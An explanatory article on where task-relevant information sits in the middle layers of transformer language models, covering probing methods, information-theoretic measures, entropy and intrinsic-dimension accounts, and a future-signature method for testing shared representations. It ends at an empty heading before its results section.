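# Locating task-relevant information in the middle layers of transformer language models, and why one best layer does not carry over

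## Layers, hidden states and what it means for information to be in a layer

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed series of steps called layers. Between layers, the text is represented only as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train simple tools to predict things from these numbers, such as a word's part of speech or the answer the model is about to give. When they do this at every layer, accuracy often peaks somewhere in the middle. How far such a peak can guide work on another model or task depends on what it means for information to be "in" a layer.

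### From text to next-token probabilities

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector (an embedding) for each one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, this vector has 1,536 numbers. Each layer then adds to the vector at each token position. The running sum at one position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer is a hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory for all the layers.

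A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a query vector from the state there and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It then averages the value vectors from those positions, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query better, and adds the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time and transforms the information gathered there. In models that generate text from left to right, attention never uses later positions, so the state at the first word of "love is blind" cannot depend on the two words after it.

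After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Models have different numbers of layers, so layer numbers do not compare well between them. The usual remedy is relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) selected layer 19 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a relative depth of 68%. In Llama-3-8B, the other model they studied in detail, which has 32 layers, the same relative depth is near layer 22. Some authors number the embeddings 0 and others start with the first transformer layer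 as 0, but in a 28-layer model this changes the relative depth by less than four percentage points.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a researcher reports that layer 12 contains the information that a sentence's subject is plural. The weakest thing this could mean is that the information is present: someone who knew the hidden states exactly, and had unlimited computing power, could do better than guess. Information theory measures this with mutual information,

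I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where Y is the property, S stands for the states, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If Y is a fair coin flip and the states settle it, the mutual information is one bit.

A stronger claim is that a given kind of predictor can extract the information from the hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from hidden states. Many probes are linear, meaning that they predict from a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures how much information a permitted family of predictors, V, can extract. This quantity, called V-information, is the lowest average log loss (the penalty for giving low probability to the true answer) that any predictor in V reaches without the state, minus the lowest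 that any reaches with it. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, it equals R² up to scale. A probe score therefore depends on the choice of probe as well as on the layer's hidden states.

How much information a probe finds in a layer can depend heavily on the type of probe. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language model with an older, recurrent design. A linear probe scored 29 out of 100 at flagging ungrammatical words, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 47, so the linear probe had missed much of the information that was there. Another task was to predict the label of a word's great-grandparent in the sentence's parse tree. The linear probe scored 68 and the larger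 one 79, while a probe of similar size that also ran over the states of other words scored 85. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model had not captured the information the task needs. It may be safer to conclude only that one word's state had not captured it, since the other words' states evidently supplied part of it.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing the information would change the output. No probe score can establish this, because a probe shows only that the information is available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) draws the same distinction between availability and causal use. Other papers use "used" in a weaker sense. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) gives each layer two scores, one from a trained linear probe and one, called "used information", from applying the model's own unembedding directly to that layer. The second score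 still measures only what can be extracted, in this case with the output head, and later layers may use the same information in a quite different form. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) instead divides the information that the model's answer carries about the correct value by the information that the hidden state carries about it. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a low ratio means that much of the information in the state never reached the answer. It does not identify the layer at which the model used the information or failed to use it. Identifying that layer requires altering the state and observing the effect.

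### Why depth adds no information about the input

The first of these claims, presence, obeys a strict rule, the data-processing inequality. For any function t,

I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Whatever one could work out from t(X), one could also work out from X, by applying t first.

A transformer is a chain of such functions. Write X for the input tokens and Sₖ for the hidden states of all positions at layer k, taken together. Those states, passed through fixed weights, determine every state at layer k + 1, and so

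I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; S₀) ≥ I(Y; S₁) ≥ I(Y; S₂) ≥ …

down to the last layer. The total can fall or stay level but it cannot rise, whatever property Y is. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) makes the same argument layer by layer for plain feed-forward networks.

In practice the total information may not even fall. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words. If no two inputs ever produce the same vector, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. This assumption is mild for real-valued vectors, though it ignores the finite precision of actual hardware. Under it, there is no need for an experiment to measure how much syntax a model contains, because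 the answer is already known. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should instead study how easily information can be extracted. They left it to others to define ease of extraction, and V-information is one candidate.

When a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it uses knowledge stored in its weights but adds no information in Shannon's sense. The name of a country already determines its capital, and Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power who knows such facts. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information, but it lets a human read it. Their V-information counts only what a given reader can extract, so computation can increase it.

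### How a single position can gain

The inequality applies to the hidden states at all positions together, but most layer studies use the states at only one or a few positions. The state at position t in layer k + 1 depends on the states at positions 1 to t in layer k. It can contain at most the information those states held together, which may be far more than the state at position t held alone.

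Gurnee and colleagues note that a state at the bottom of the network encodes little more than the identity of its own token. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B on 262,144 sentences. At a fixed token position, entropy was higher in deeper layers. Within one layer, it rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. This is only indirect evidence that deeper states hold more task-relevant information, because entropy measures how varied the states are, not how much they hold about a given task. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tests a specific task, predicting from a hidden state how many tokens the model has still to write. In Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems, a probe on the bare embeddings did far worse than the main probe, which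 had access to all the layers, so the current token alone could not have supplied the signal.

A two-token example shows the difference between gathering information at a position and making it accessible to a linear probe. Let each token be "red" or "blue" with equal chance, and let Y be whether the two match. At the embeddings, the second position holds only the second colour, so the probability of a match is still one half. In layer 1, attention copies the first colour over. The second position now has enough information to determine Y, but a linear probe still fails because no straight line separates red–red and blue–blue from the mixed pairs. The probe's log loss is lowest when it predicts a probability of one half for every pair. In layer 2, the feed-forward network computes the match and writes it as a separate number. Layer 3 then subtracts that number, perhaps because it isn't needed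 to predict the next token.

| Stage | Held at the second token | Present at the second token | Extractable there by a linear probe | Present at both tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | second colour | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Layer 1 | both colours | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Layer 2 | both colours and the match | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Layer 3 | both colours | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

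The linear probe's score at the second token peaks sharply at layer 2, although that layer adds no new information about the input. A probe with a hidden layer, trained on the same states, would give a curve that jumps at layer 1 and then stays flat, so the best layer would be different. Real curves are much less clean, but the same reasoning applies. A peak can mean that information has been gathered at the chosen position, that it is in a form that suits the chosen probe, or both. It cannot mean that the layer contains information about the input that the earlier layers lacked as a whole.

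Comparing layers by their separate scores can also mislead when a deeper layer has lost some information about word identity but gained context. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a method from Hewitt and colleagues (2021), who trained one probe on the embeddings and another on the embeddings joined to a deeper layer. The difference between the two scores measures what the layer adds for that kind of probe, and deeper layers added more than their separate scores had suggested. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that generates human movement. A linear probe on the model's last layer predicted the balance of the finished motion better than a direct calculation from the model's current estimate did. Calling this hidden knowledge is fair only if the layer also beats, or adds to, an equally flexible probe of the estimate.

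### What an interface would have to be

A good middle layer is appealing partly because it might serve as an interface, a representation that several later computations, or an outside tool, can read in the same way. The term comes from software, where many programs can use one service through one agreed format. Gurnee and colleagues describe something similar, a "broadcast format" that many circuits in a model read from and write to.

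To show an interface, one must show that one stored form serves many later operations, so a high probe score for one question is not enough. Ma and colleagues describe two states of a simulated computer memory that return the same value now but different values after a later instruction adds one or moves a value. A probe for the current answer would treat the two states as identical, but carrying out the next instruction requires telling them apart.

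A universal interface would require the same layer and the same reader to work across tasks and models. This is impossible in the strict sense, because the hidden states of Llama-3-8B have 4,096 numbers and a probe built for Qwen's 1,536 cannot take them as input. Weaker versions are still possible. One layer and one reader might work for many tasks within a single model, or the same relative depth might work in several models with a new probe for each. Ma and colleagues claim only to identify a relative stage of computation, and they explicitly do not claim that layer 19 is the right one for other architectures or tasks.

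### The older picture of early and late layers

Researchers expected early layers to hold surface features, later layers to build up meaning, and the last layer, from which the model makes its predictions, to offer the best features for other uses. Work on ELMo in 2018 had suggested this, with local syntax in its lower layers and more complex semantics in its higher layers.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave the best-known account of how linguistic information is ordered across layers. They froze BERT and trained probes for eight labelling tasks, using two measures to locate each task. For the first, they let a probe mix all the layers and recorded the weight it learned for each. For the second, they added layers one at a time and recorded the gain in score. Both measures put the tasks in roughly the order of a traditional language-processing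 system, with parts of speech first, then constituents and dependencies, then semantic roles, then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each task also sat at about the same relative position in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

In the 24-layer model, the largest gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, so the two measures gave rather different depths for the same information. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy examples that shallow statistics can resolve. Individual sentences did not always follow the overall order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place and relabelled it an organisation (the sports team) only after the semantic role had become clear. Tenney and colleagues also warned that their probes could miss a pattern that was present,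 and that finding a pattern does not explain how the model uses it.

Liu and colleagues compared six models on seventeen tasks in the same year, with a linear probe on every layer. In the recurrent versions of ELMo, the first layer was consistently the most useful. In the transformers, the best layer varied with the task and was usually near the middle. To explain part of this pattern, they retrained an output head on each layer of the ELMo variants and measured how well it predicted neighbouring words. Layers that did better at this tended to do worse on the probing tasks, which suggests that layers suited to the training objective are less general. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises 2019 work by Voita and colleagues, who found that different training objectives lead to different patterns of information loss and reconstruction across layers. By the data-processing inequality,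 information lost from the full set of states cannot be reconstructed in later layers, but information can be lost and then reconstructed at a single position or for a particular reader, such as a probe.

Even so, most applications kept taking their features from the final layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) still described this as the conventional wisdom in *Layer by Layer*, but they tested it on 32 tasks and found that some intermediate layer nearly always did better.

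## What can be decoded at each depth

The simplest way to score a layer is to train a linear probe on it. Researchers run labelled text through the model with its weights frozen and save the hidden state h at a chosen token position in one layer. They then fit a table of weights W and a vector b so that

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

gives high probability to the correct label y. Repeating this for every layer, with the same examples and settings, gives one score per layer to plot against depth. The scores are easy to produce, but some of what they measure is the probe's own learning.

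### Separating the probe's learning from the model's encoding

Researchers split the labelled examples into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing settings such as the penalty on large weights, and a test set for the final score. Held-out data are especially important because hidden states have so many dimensions. A linear probe on the 1,536 numbers of a Qwen2.5-1.5B state can fit any two-way labelling of up to 1,537 examples, even labels from coin flips, unless the states happen to be affinely dependent, so its accuracy on a training set of that size shows nothing about the model.

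The training and test sets also must not share anything the probe could memorise. If the task is to tell nouns from verbs, and "table" occurs in both sets, the probe can score well just by learning that "table" is usually a noun.

A control task measures how much of a probe's score could come from memorising words. The researcher gives every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic content, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Suppose probes at layer 1 get 95% of parts of speech and 90% of random labels right, while probes at layer 12 get 94% and 70%. The part-of-speech score is slightly higher at layer 1, but the gap between the two tasks is 5 points there and 24 at layer 12, so layer 12 is the better candidate for a layer that encodes part of speech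 rather than just the word. Subtracting the control score can easily change the shape of a layer curve, because word identity tends to be easiest to read near the embeddings.

A description-length score instead charges for the examples the probe needs. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the first n₁ labels without help. Both sides train a probe on them, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples n₁, n₂, and so on, the total length in bits is

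L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels nᵢ + 1 to nᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first nᵢ examples. Take 1,000 yes/no labels and two layers at which the probe eventually needs 0.3 bits per label. If it gets there after 50 labels at one layer and after 500 at the other, and each label costs one bit until then, the totals are 50 + 285 = 335 bits and 500 + 150 = 650 bits. Final accuracy could be the same at both layers, although the first makes the property much easier to learn.

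### Intermediate layers on 32 embedding tasks

Skean and colleagues showed that some intermediate layer nearly always outperforms the last on ordinary benchmark tasks. They used each layer's hidden states as embeddings of whole texts and scored them on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are left-to-right transformers, and BERT, which attends in both directions. They also tested LLM2Vec, a family of Llama 3 versions retrained to attend in both directions and produce embeddings, and Mamba, a state-space model that replaces attention with a running summary, updated at every token.

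The best layer often lay around the middle of the network, and its average gain over the last layer ranged from 2% to 16%. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, had already compared three models on the same benchmark, with gains of 2 to 4 points:

| Model | Tasks on which the last layer was not the best | Average score, last layer | Average score, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
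| LLM2Vec 8B | 100% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 96.6% | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba 130M | 100% | 46.9% | 50.9% |

Some of each gain is probably luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But it would be odd if luck alone made an earlier layer beat the last one so consistently across three quite different designs.

Ten of the 32 tasks are classification tasks, for which the benchmark trains a small classifier on the embeddings, much like a probe. The other 22 (nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking and three on matching pairs) group or compare the embeddings by distance, so a layer does well on them only if similar texts already lie close together. A direction that dominates every vector affects these distances, even though a linear probe can ignore it. A last layer could therefore do badly on most of the benchmark and still hold the relevant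 information in a form that a linear probe would find.

### Scoring layers without labels

Skean and colleagues also looked for properties of the hidden states that would predict these scores without any labelled data. Their main tool was matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. Let Z have one row per token of a prompt, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the matrix ZZᵀ. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and

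S_α(Z) = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^α.

As α approaches 1 this becomes the familiar −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the version that they mostly used.

Four token vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another give four eigenvalues of 1. Each eigenvalue's share of the total is 0.25, and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four vectors. Stretching only the first vector, to a squared length of 97, changes the eigenvalues to 97, 1, 1 and 1 and the shares to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy falls to 0.24 bits. By this measure, the four tokens now occupy little more than one direction, although three of them have not changed.

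In Pythia-410M, the entropy of a prompt's tokens dips sharply in the middle layers. The curve is flatter in Mamba, and entropy stays high throughout BERT. Pythia's dip deepens during training, while its earliest layers settle quickly. The dip is also deeper in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Skean and colleagues interpreted the dip as the model filtering out detail, and suggested that the middle layers balance keeping useful information with discarding noise.

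They tested seven label-free measures, including entropy, curvature (the average angle by which the path from one token's vector to the next turns), and several measures of how much corrupting the text with typing errors changes its embedding. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, every measure was strongly associated with average task score. The association was strongest for curvature and two of the corruption measures, DiME and InfoNCE. In BERT, it was strongest for a third corruption measure, LiDAR, and for the entropy of whole-prompt embeddings.

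These associations are of limited use for choosing a layer. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the two dozen layers of one model supply far fewer than two dozen independent data points, and any two measures that change smoothly with depth may appear strongly related. The best measure also differed between Pythia and BERT, so someone with a new model and no labels would not know which to trust. In Pythia-410M, layers with higher DiME values tended to do worse on the tasks, even though a high value means that two corrupted copies of a prompt get similar vectors, which should help.

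In their 2024 paper, Skean and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between Llama3-8B's intermediate-layer entropy and its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They found no correlation in Mamba2-8B, and suggested that Llama compresses information more effectively. However, Mamba2 scored 26.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was hardly any above-chance performance for entropy to correlate with.

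### The generalization ridge

In *The Generalization Ridge* (2025, revised April 2026), Chang, Deng and Chen fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and estimated the mutual information between the last token's hidden state at each layer and the correct next token. In their simplest task, the model reads nine numbers from an arithmetic progression that wraps around at 13, each with a random number attached as noise, and has to give the tenth. They also tested the models on progressions that wrap around at values not used in training.

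Their estimate works on 50 to 100 examples at a time. They scale each state to length 1 and fill a table G with the similarity exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2) of every pair of states u and v. They make a second table in the same way from the embeddings of the correct answers. After scaling each table so that its diagonal adds up to 1, they compute

I = H(G_state) + H(G_answer) − H(G_state ∘ G_answer),

where H is the matrix-based entropy of a table and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry, again followed by scaling. Broadly, the estimate is high when the states differ from one another in a pattern that matches the differences between the answers.

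Across models and tasks the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked in the upper middle and then fell. Chang and colleagues call this peak the generalization ridge. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, on the number task, they also recorded the accuracy of answers taken directly after each layer:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, progressions as in training | Accuracy, other progressions |
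|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The rise is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the estimate covers only the last token position, and attention can bring in information from the earlier numbers. Chang and colleagues also found that attention to task-relevant tokens in this model peaked at layer 8, two layers before the estimate peaked. We would expect this order if the model first gathers the numbers and then computes with them.

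The inequality would also permit the fall, but the accuracy figures make a real loss of that size very unlikely. With 13 equally likely answers, complete knowledge of the answer is 3.7 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard bound linking error rates to information, implies that a state from which the answer can be read 93% of the time holds at least about 3.1 bits. So on progressions like those in training, the last layer can have lost at most 0.6 bits, however much layer 10 held. Yet the estimate drops by more than 90%, to its value at layer 6, where accuracy was zero.

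A likely cause is that the estimate depends on how far apart the states are. If 100 states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between any two, the entropy of their similarity table is only about 0.1 (in natural-log units). The estimated information cannot exceed that entropy, even if the small differences between states separate the 13 answers perfectly. Chang and colleagues describe later layers as moving towards lower entropy. Their ridge probably marks the depth at which the broad arrangement of the states matches that of the answers.

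The effect on accuracy is smaller but more solid. From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy rose by 40 points on progressions like those in training and fell by 7 points on the others. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from general rules towards memorised patterns. To check this, they froze the fine-tuned models and trained only a multiplier for each layer's contribution. The multipliers gave less weight to the final layers when trained on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, except where the task was easy for the model, as the number task was for Llama. The peak in the estimate also moved, from the upper middle layers to early-to-intermediate ones, when two of the models wrote news summaries.

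### Predicting brain activity

Linear maps can also predict brain activity from a model's hidden states. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, did this for people listening to podcasts, using six text models and three speech models. They had brain scans of three people and electrode recordings from nine. The best layer in the text models was 40% to 70% of the way through. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and found the same general trend, with plenty of variation. In one study, LLaMA models peaked fairly early, OPT models peaked about three-quarters of the way through, and the encoder of the speech model Whisper kept improving with depth. In another, on video models, the fit declined from the early layers onwards. Because the 25 studies differ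 in data and scoring, López-Cardona and colleagues treat the effect of depth as a qualitative pattern.

### Explanations for the peak

Skean and colleagues' compression account tries to explain why task scores rise and then fall with depth, since a layer could discard too little detail or too much. The account fits Pythia, where the entropy dip and the best task scores both occur at intermediate depth. It fits Mamba poorly, because Mamba's entropy curve is much flatter but choosing its best layer over the last still gained 4.0 points, compared with 3.5 for Pythia. BERT hardly compresses at all, and Skean and colleagues report better intermediate layers there too, so a deep entropy dip is evidently not necessary for a peak in task scores.

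The dip is also doubtful as a measure of lost detail. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced it to a single token, usually the marker that opens the text, whose vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others in the middle layers. They proved that one such vector must produce low entropy. If M is its squared length, R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths and a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with it, then the largest eigenvalue of ZZᵀ is at least M + aR. In the four-token example, M = 97, R = 3 and a = 0, so the bound is 97, which equals the eigenvalue found there. In the models they tested, aR was small compared with M throughout the dip, so the long vector accounted for nearly all of the dip.

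Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tested this by intervention. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the opening token in Llama3-8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the long vector builds up in several stages, they had to remove all of the stages to eliminate the dip. This is good evidence about what causes the dip, but it doesn't show whether the dip helps on any task. They propose that performance on embedding tasks peaks during compression. In their scheme, though, compression lasts from about 20% to 85% of the depth, so a best layer anywhere near the middle would fall inside it by default. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same theory to justify a different choice. For Evo, a model trained on DNA, it recommends layer 10, just before compression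 sets in at layer 11.

Another account is that the middle layers build the most abstract features. Cheng and colleagues measured this indirectly, through intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which states vary around their neighbours. Intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers even though entropy is low there. This is possible because the two measures use different sets of states. Skean and colleagues' entropy compares the tokens within one prompt, where the very long vector at the start dominates. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of 10,000 different texts, which can still vary richly.

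Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, had already found that layers with higher intrinsic dimension predict brain activity better. They proposed that a model first composes abstract features and then turns them into a prediction. In the 2026 study, the rank correlation across layers between dimension and the fit to brain scans was at least 0.82 in five of the six text models, but 0.33 and not statistically significant in the smallest Pythia. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models to predict brain activity, which increased both the dimension and the semantic content of the states. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that raising the dimension would improve the fit.

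Neither finding explains why scores drop near the end. The usual answer is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and lose features that other tasks need. Cheng and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that being good at next-token prediction is not what makes a layer good at predicting brain scans. In their text models, next-token error fell steadily with depth and was always lowest at the last layer, well after the layer that best predicted the scans. When they used both intrinsic dimension and next-token error to explain how well layers predicted the scans, intrinsic dimension had a clear effect and next-token error had none. These results don't show whether being good at next-token prediction makes a layer worse for other tasks. The closest evidence is still Liu and colleagues' 2019 finding that the ELMo layers best at predicting neighbouring words tended to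 do worse on probing tasks.

If specialisation causes the drop, changing what the last layer is trained for should reduce it. LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 retrained to produce embeddings, is a rough test. Its best layer beat its last by 2.1 points, the smallest gap of the three models in the 2024 comparison, but the last layer still never performed best. The models also differ in size and design, so the smaller gap may have another cause.

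Skean and colleagues found a sharper contrast in image models. In four of the five they tested, accuracy on a standard image-labelling task rose all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image from the earlier ones. Like Pythia, it showed both an entropy dip and a peak in accuracy at intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues concluded that left-to-right prediction causes the mid-depth pattern. That may be right for the entropy dip, but BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last layer on text tasks, even though BERT does not predict from left to right. The specialisation account fits ViT, one of the four models that improved up to the last layer, because ViT was trained on labelled images and its last layer was therefore already suited to a labelling test. It fits less well with BEiT, another of the four, which learned by filling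 in hidden patches much as BERT fills in hidden words. If specialising in that objective makes BERT's last layer less useful, BEiT's accuracy should also have dropped at the end.

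## Measuring information that several operations share

A high probe score for one question does not show that a hidden state is an interface, because later requests may need other information from it.

### Two memories with the same current answer

Suppose a model reads a description of a computer memory with two registers, A and B. In memory 1, A holds 3 and B holds 5. In memory 2, A holds 3 and B holds 8. The correct answers to four possible requests are:

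| Request | Memory 1 | Memory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What is in A? | 3 | 3 |
| Add one to A. What is in A now? | 4 | 4 |
| Copy B into A. What is in A now? | 5 | 8 |
| Is B greater than 6? | no | yes |

A probe for the current value of A would be just as accurate if the model no longer encoded B, even though the model's answers to the last two requests would then be guesses.

Adding a probe for B does not show whether the requests share a representation. The model might store B's value twice, in separate groups of numbers, with the copying circuit reading one and the comparing circuit reading the other. A probe would then recover B easily, but overwriting one group would change the answer to only one request.

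In their July 2026 preprint, Ma and colleagues try to measure which differences between states matter for later requests, and whether a single compact code can hold those differences for all the requests at once. They call the later requests operations.

### Future signatures

They first run the model on a prefix, such as the description of the registers, and save the hidden state h at one layer and one token position. Only then do they draw an operation k from a fixed set K, the operation bank, and append it to the prefix as text. They record the probability that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary as the answer y, and repeat this with other operations. If x₁…xₜ are the tokens of the prefix, the answer distribution for one operation is

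σₖ(h) = p(y | x₁…xₜ, k),

and the future signature is the whole set of them, Σ_K(h) = {σₖ(h) : k in K}.

Drawing the operation last keeps its name and wording out of the saved state. In a left-to-right model, later text cannot change the prefix's hidden states, so one stored prefix can be reused for any number of operations. *Flide* (2026), which describes software for running many questions from one stored state, proves that each question gets the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors, as if the model had processed only the prefix and that question.

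Computational mechanics already identifies states by their possible futures. Two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) applies this definition to agents and their surroundings. A future signature is coarser because the operation bank is finite. With only the first two requests in the bank, the two memories would have the same signature, and adding the copy instruction would separate them. Adding an operation can split a group of states that share a signature, but it can't merge states whose signatures already differ.

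Some separate evidence suggests that hidden states reflect more than one possible continuation. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found a clear correlation between how uncertain a model was at different tokens of its reasoning and how easily controlling its activations could steer it. But those are continuations the model might produce by itself, whereas an operation bank contains requests from outside.

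The notation σₖ(h) presents a signature as a function of one hidden state, but the formula above conditions on the whole prefix, because the text of an operation can attend to every earlier position. The supplement to the preprint gives a different quantity, p(y | h, k), which conditions on the single saved state instead of the prefix. If the prefix contains "B = 5" near its beginning, the model can look the value up there when the copy instruction arrives, even if the saved state doesn't contain it. Strictly speaking, then, a signature belongs to a prefix, and how much of it any one hidden state determines is an empirical question.

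To compare a state with an imperfect copy of it, ĥ, Ma and colleagues average a distance between answer distributions over the operations:

distortion(h, ĥ) = meanₖ JS(σₖ(h), σₖ(ĥ)).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q) / 2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m),

where the sums run over all possible answers. It is 0 when p and q are identical. When they have no possible answer in common, it reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If a model is certain of the correct answers to the four requests, the distortion between the two memories is (0 + 0 + 0.693 + 0.693) / 4 = 0.347 nats. Milder changes count for much less. Going from 80–20 odds between two answers to even odds gives a divergence of only 0.05.

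### Four ways to encode a state

The next step is to compress the hidden state while keeping its signature. An encoder E turns the state into a shorter code c, and a reconstructor R turns the code back into a full state:

c = E(h, k), ĥ = R(c, k).

In the main experiments the code has 64 numbers, compared with 1,536 in a hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ma and colleagues compare four arrangements:

| Code | Arrangement | Components |
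|---|---|---|
| Shared | One encoder for all operations, so the operation can matter only when something reads the code | 1 |
| Local | Separate encoders and reconstructors for different operations | 6 |
| Mixture | Several codes, combined by a gate that depends on the operation | 4 |
| Distributed | Many components, none with a special role | 16 |

For the two-register memory, a Shared code stores A once and B once, while a Local code could store A separately for each of the first two requests and B separately for each of the last two. Either code could support perfect answers, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

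### Description length and Sharedness Gain

Ma and colleagues therefore rank the codes by description length, using the block-by-block method that researchers also apply to probe labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed description length as a replacement for probe accuracy, and their results show why it can be more informative. They probed ELMo for parts of speech and for a control task with random labels. At the first layer above the embeddings, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to transmit and the random labels took 515.

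In the version for future signatures, the thing to transmit is a set of answer distributions. The examples come in 20 blocks, D₁ to D₂₀. If L₀ is the cost of the first block before any training, and p_{A,<b} is candidate A after training on the blocks before b, the total length is

L(A) = L₀(D₁) + Σ_b −log p_{A,<b}(Σ_b | h_b, k_b), for b = 2 to 20.

The Sharedness Gain is the length saved by using one code for everything instead of the best alternative:

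SG = min{L(Local), L(Mixture), L(Distributed)} − L(Shared).

A positive gain counts only if the Shared code's distortion also stays below a set limit in every task family. Otherwise, a code could show a gain by discarding information that is hard to store.

Suppose four operations all depend on register B, and an encoder needs 50 examples to learn to read it. Each answer takes 1 nat to encode until then and 0.3 nats afterwards. With 400 examples spread evenly over the operations, Shared uses 50 × 1 + 350 × 0.3 = 155 nats. Local has to learn B separately for each operation, so it uses 200 × 1 + 200 × 0.3 = 260 nats. Shared is 105 nats shorter, a gain of about 0.26 nats per example, even though both codes end up equally accurate. With 4,000 examples the difference is still 105 nats, but the gain per example falls to about 0.026 nats. The gain per example therefore depends on the amount of data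 as well as on the model.

### Results for Qwen and Llama

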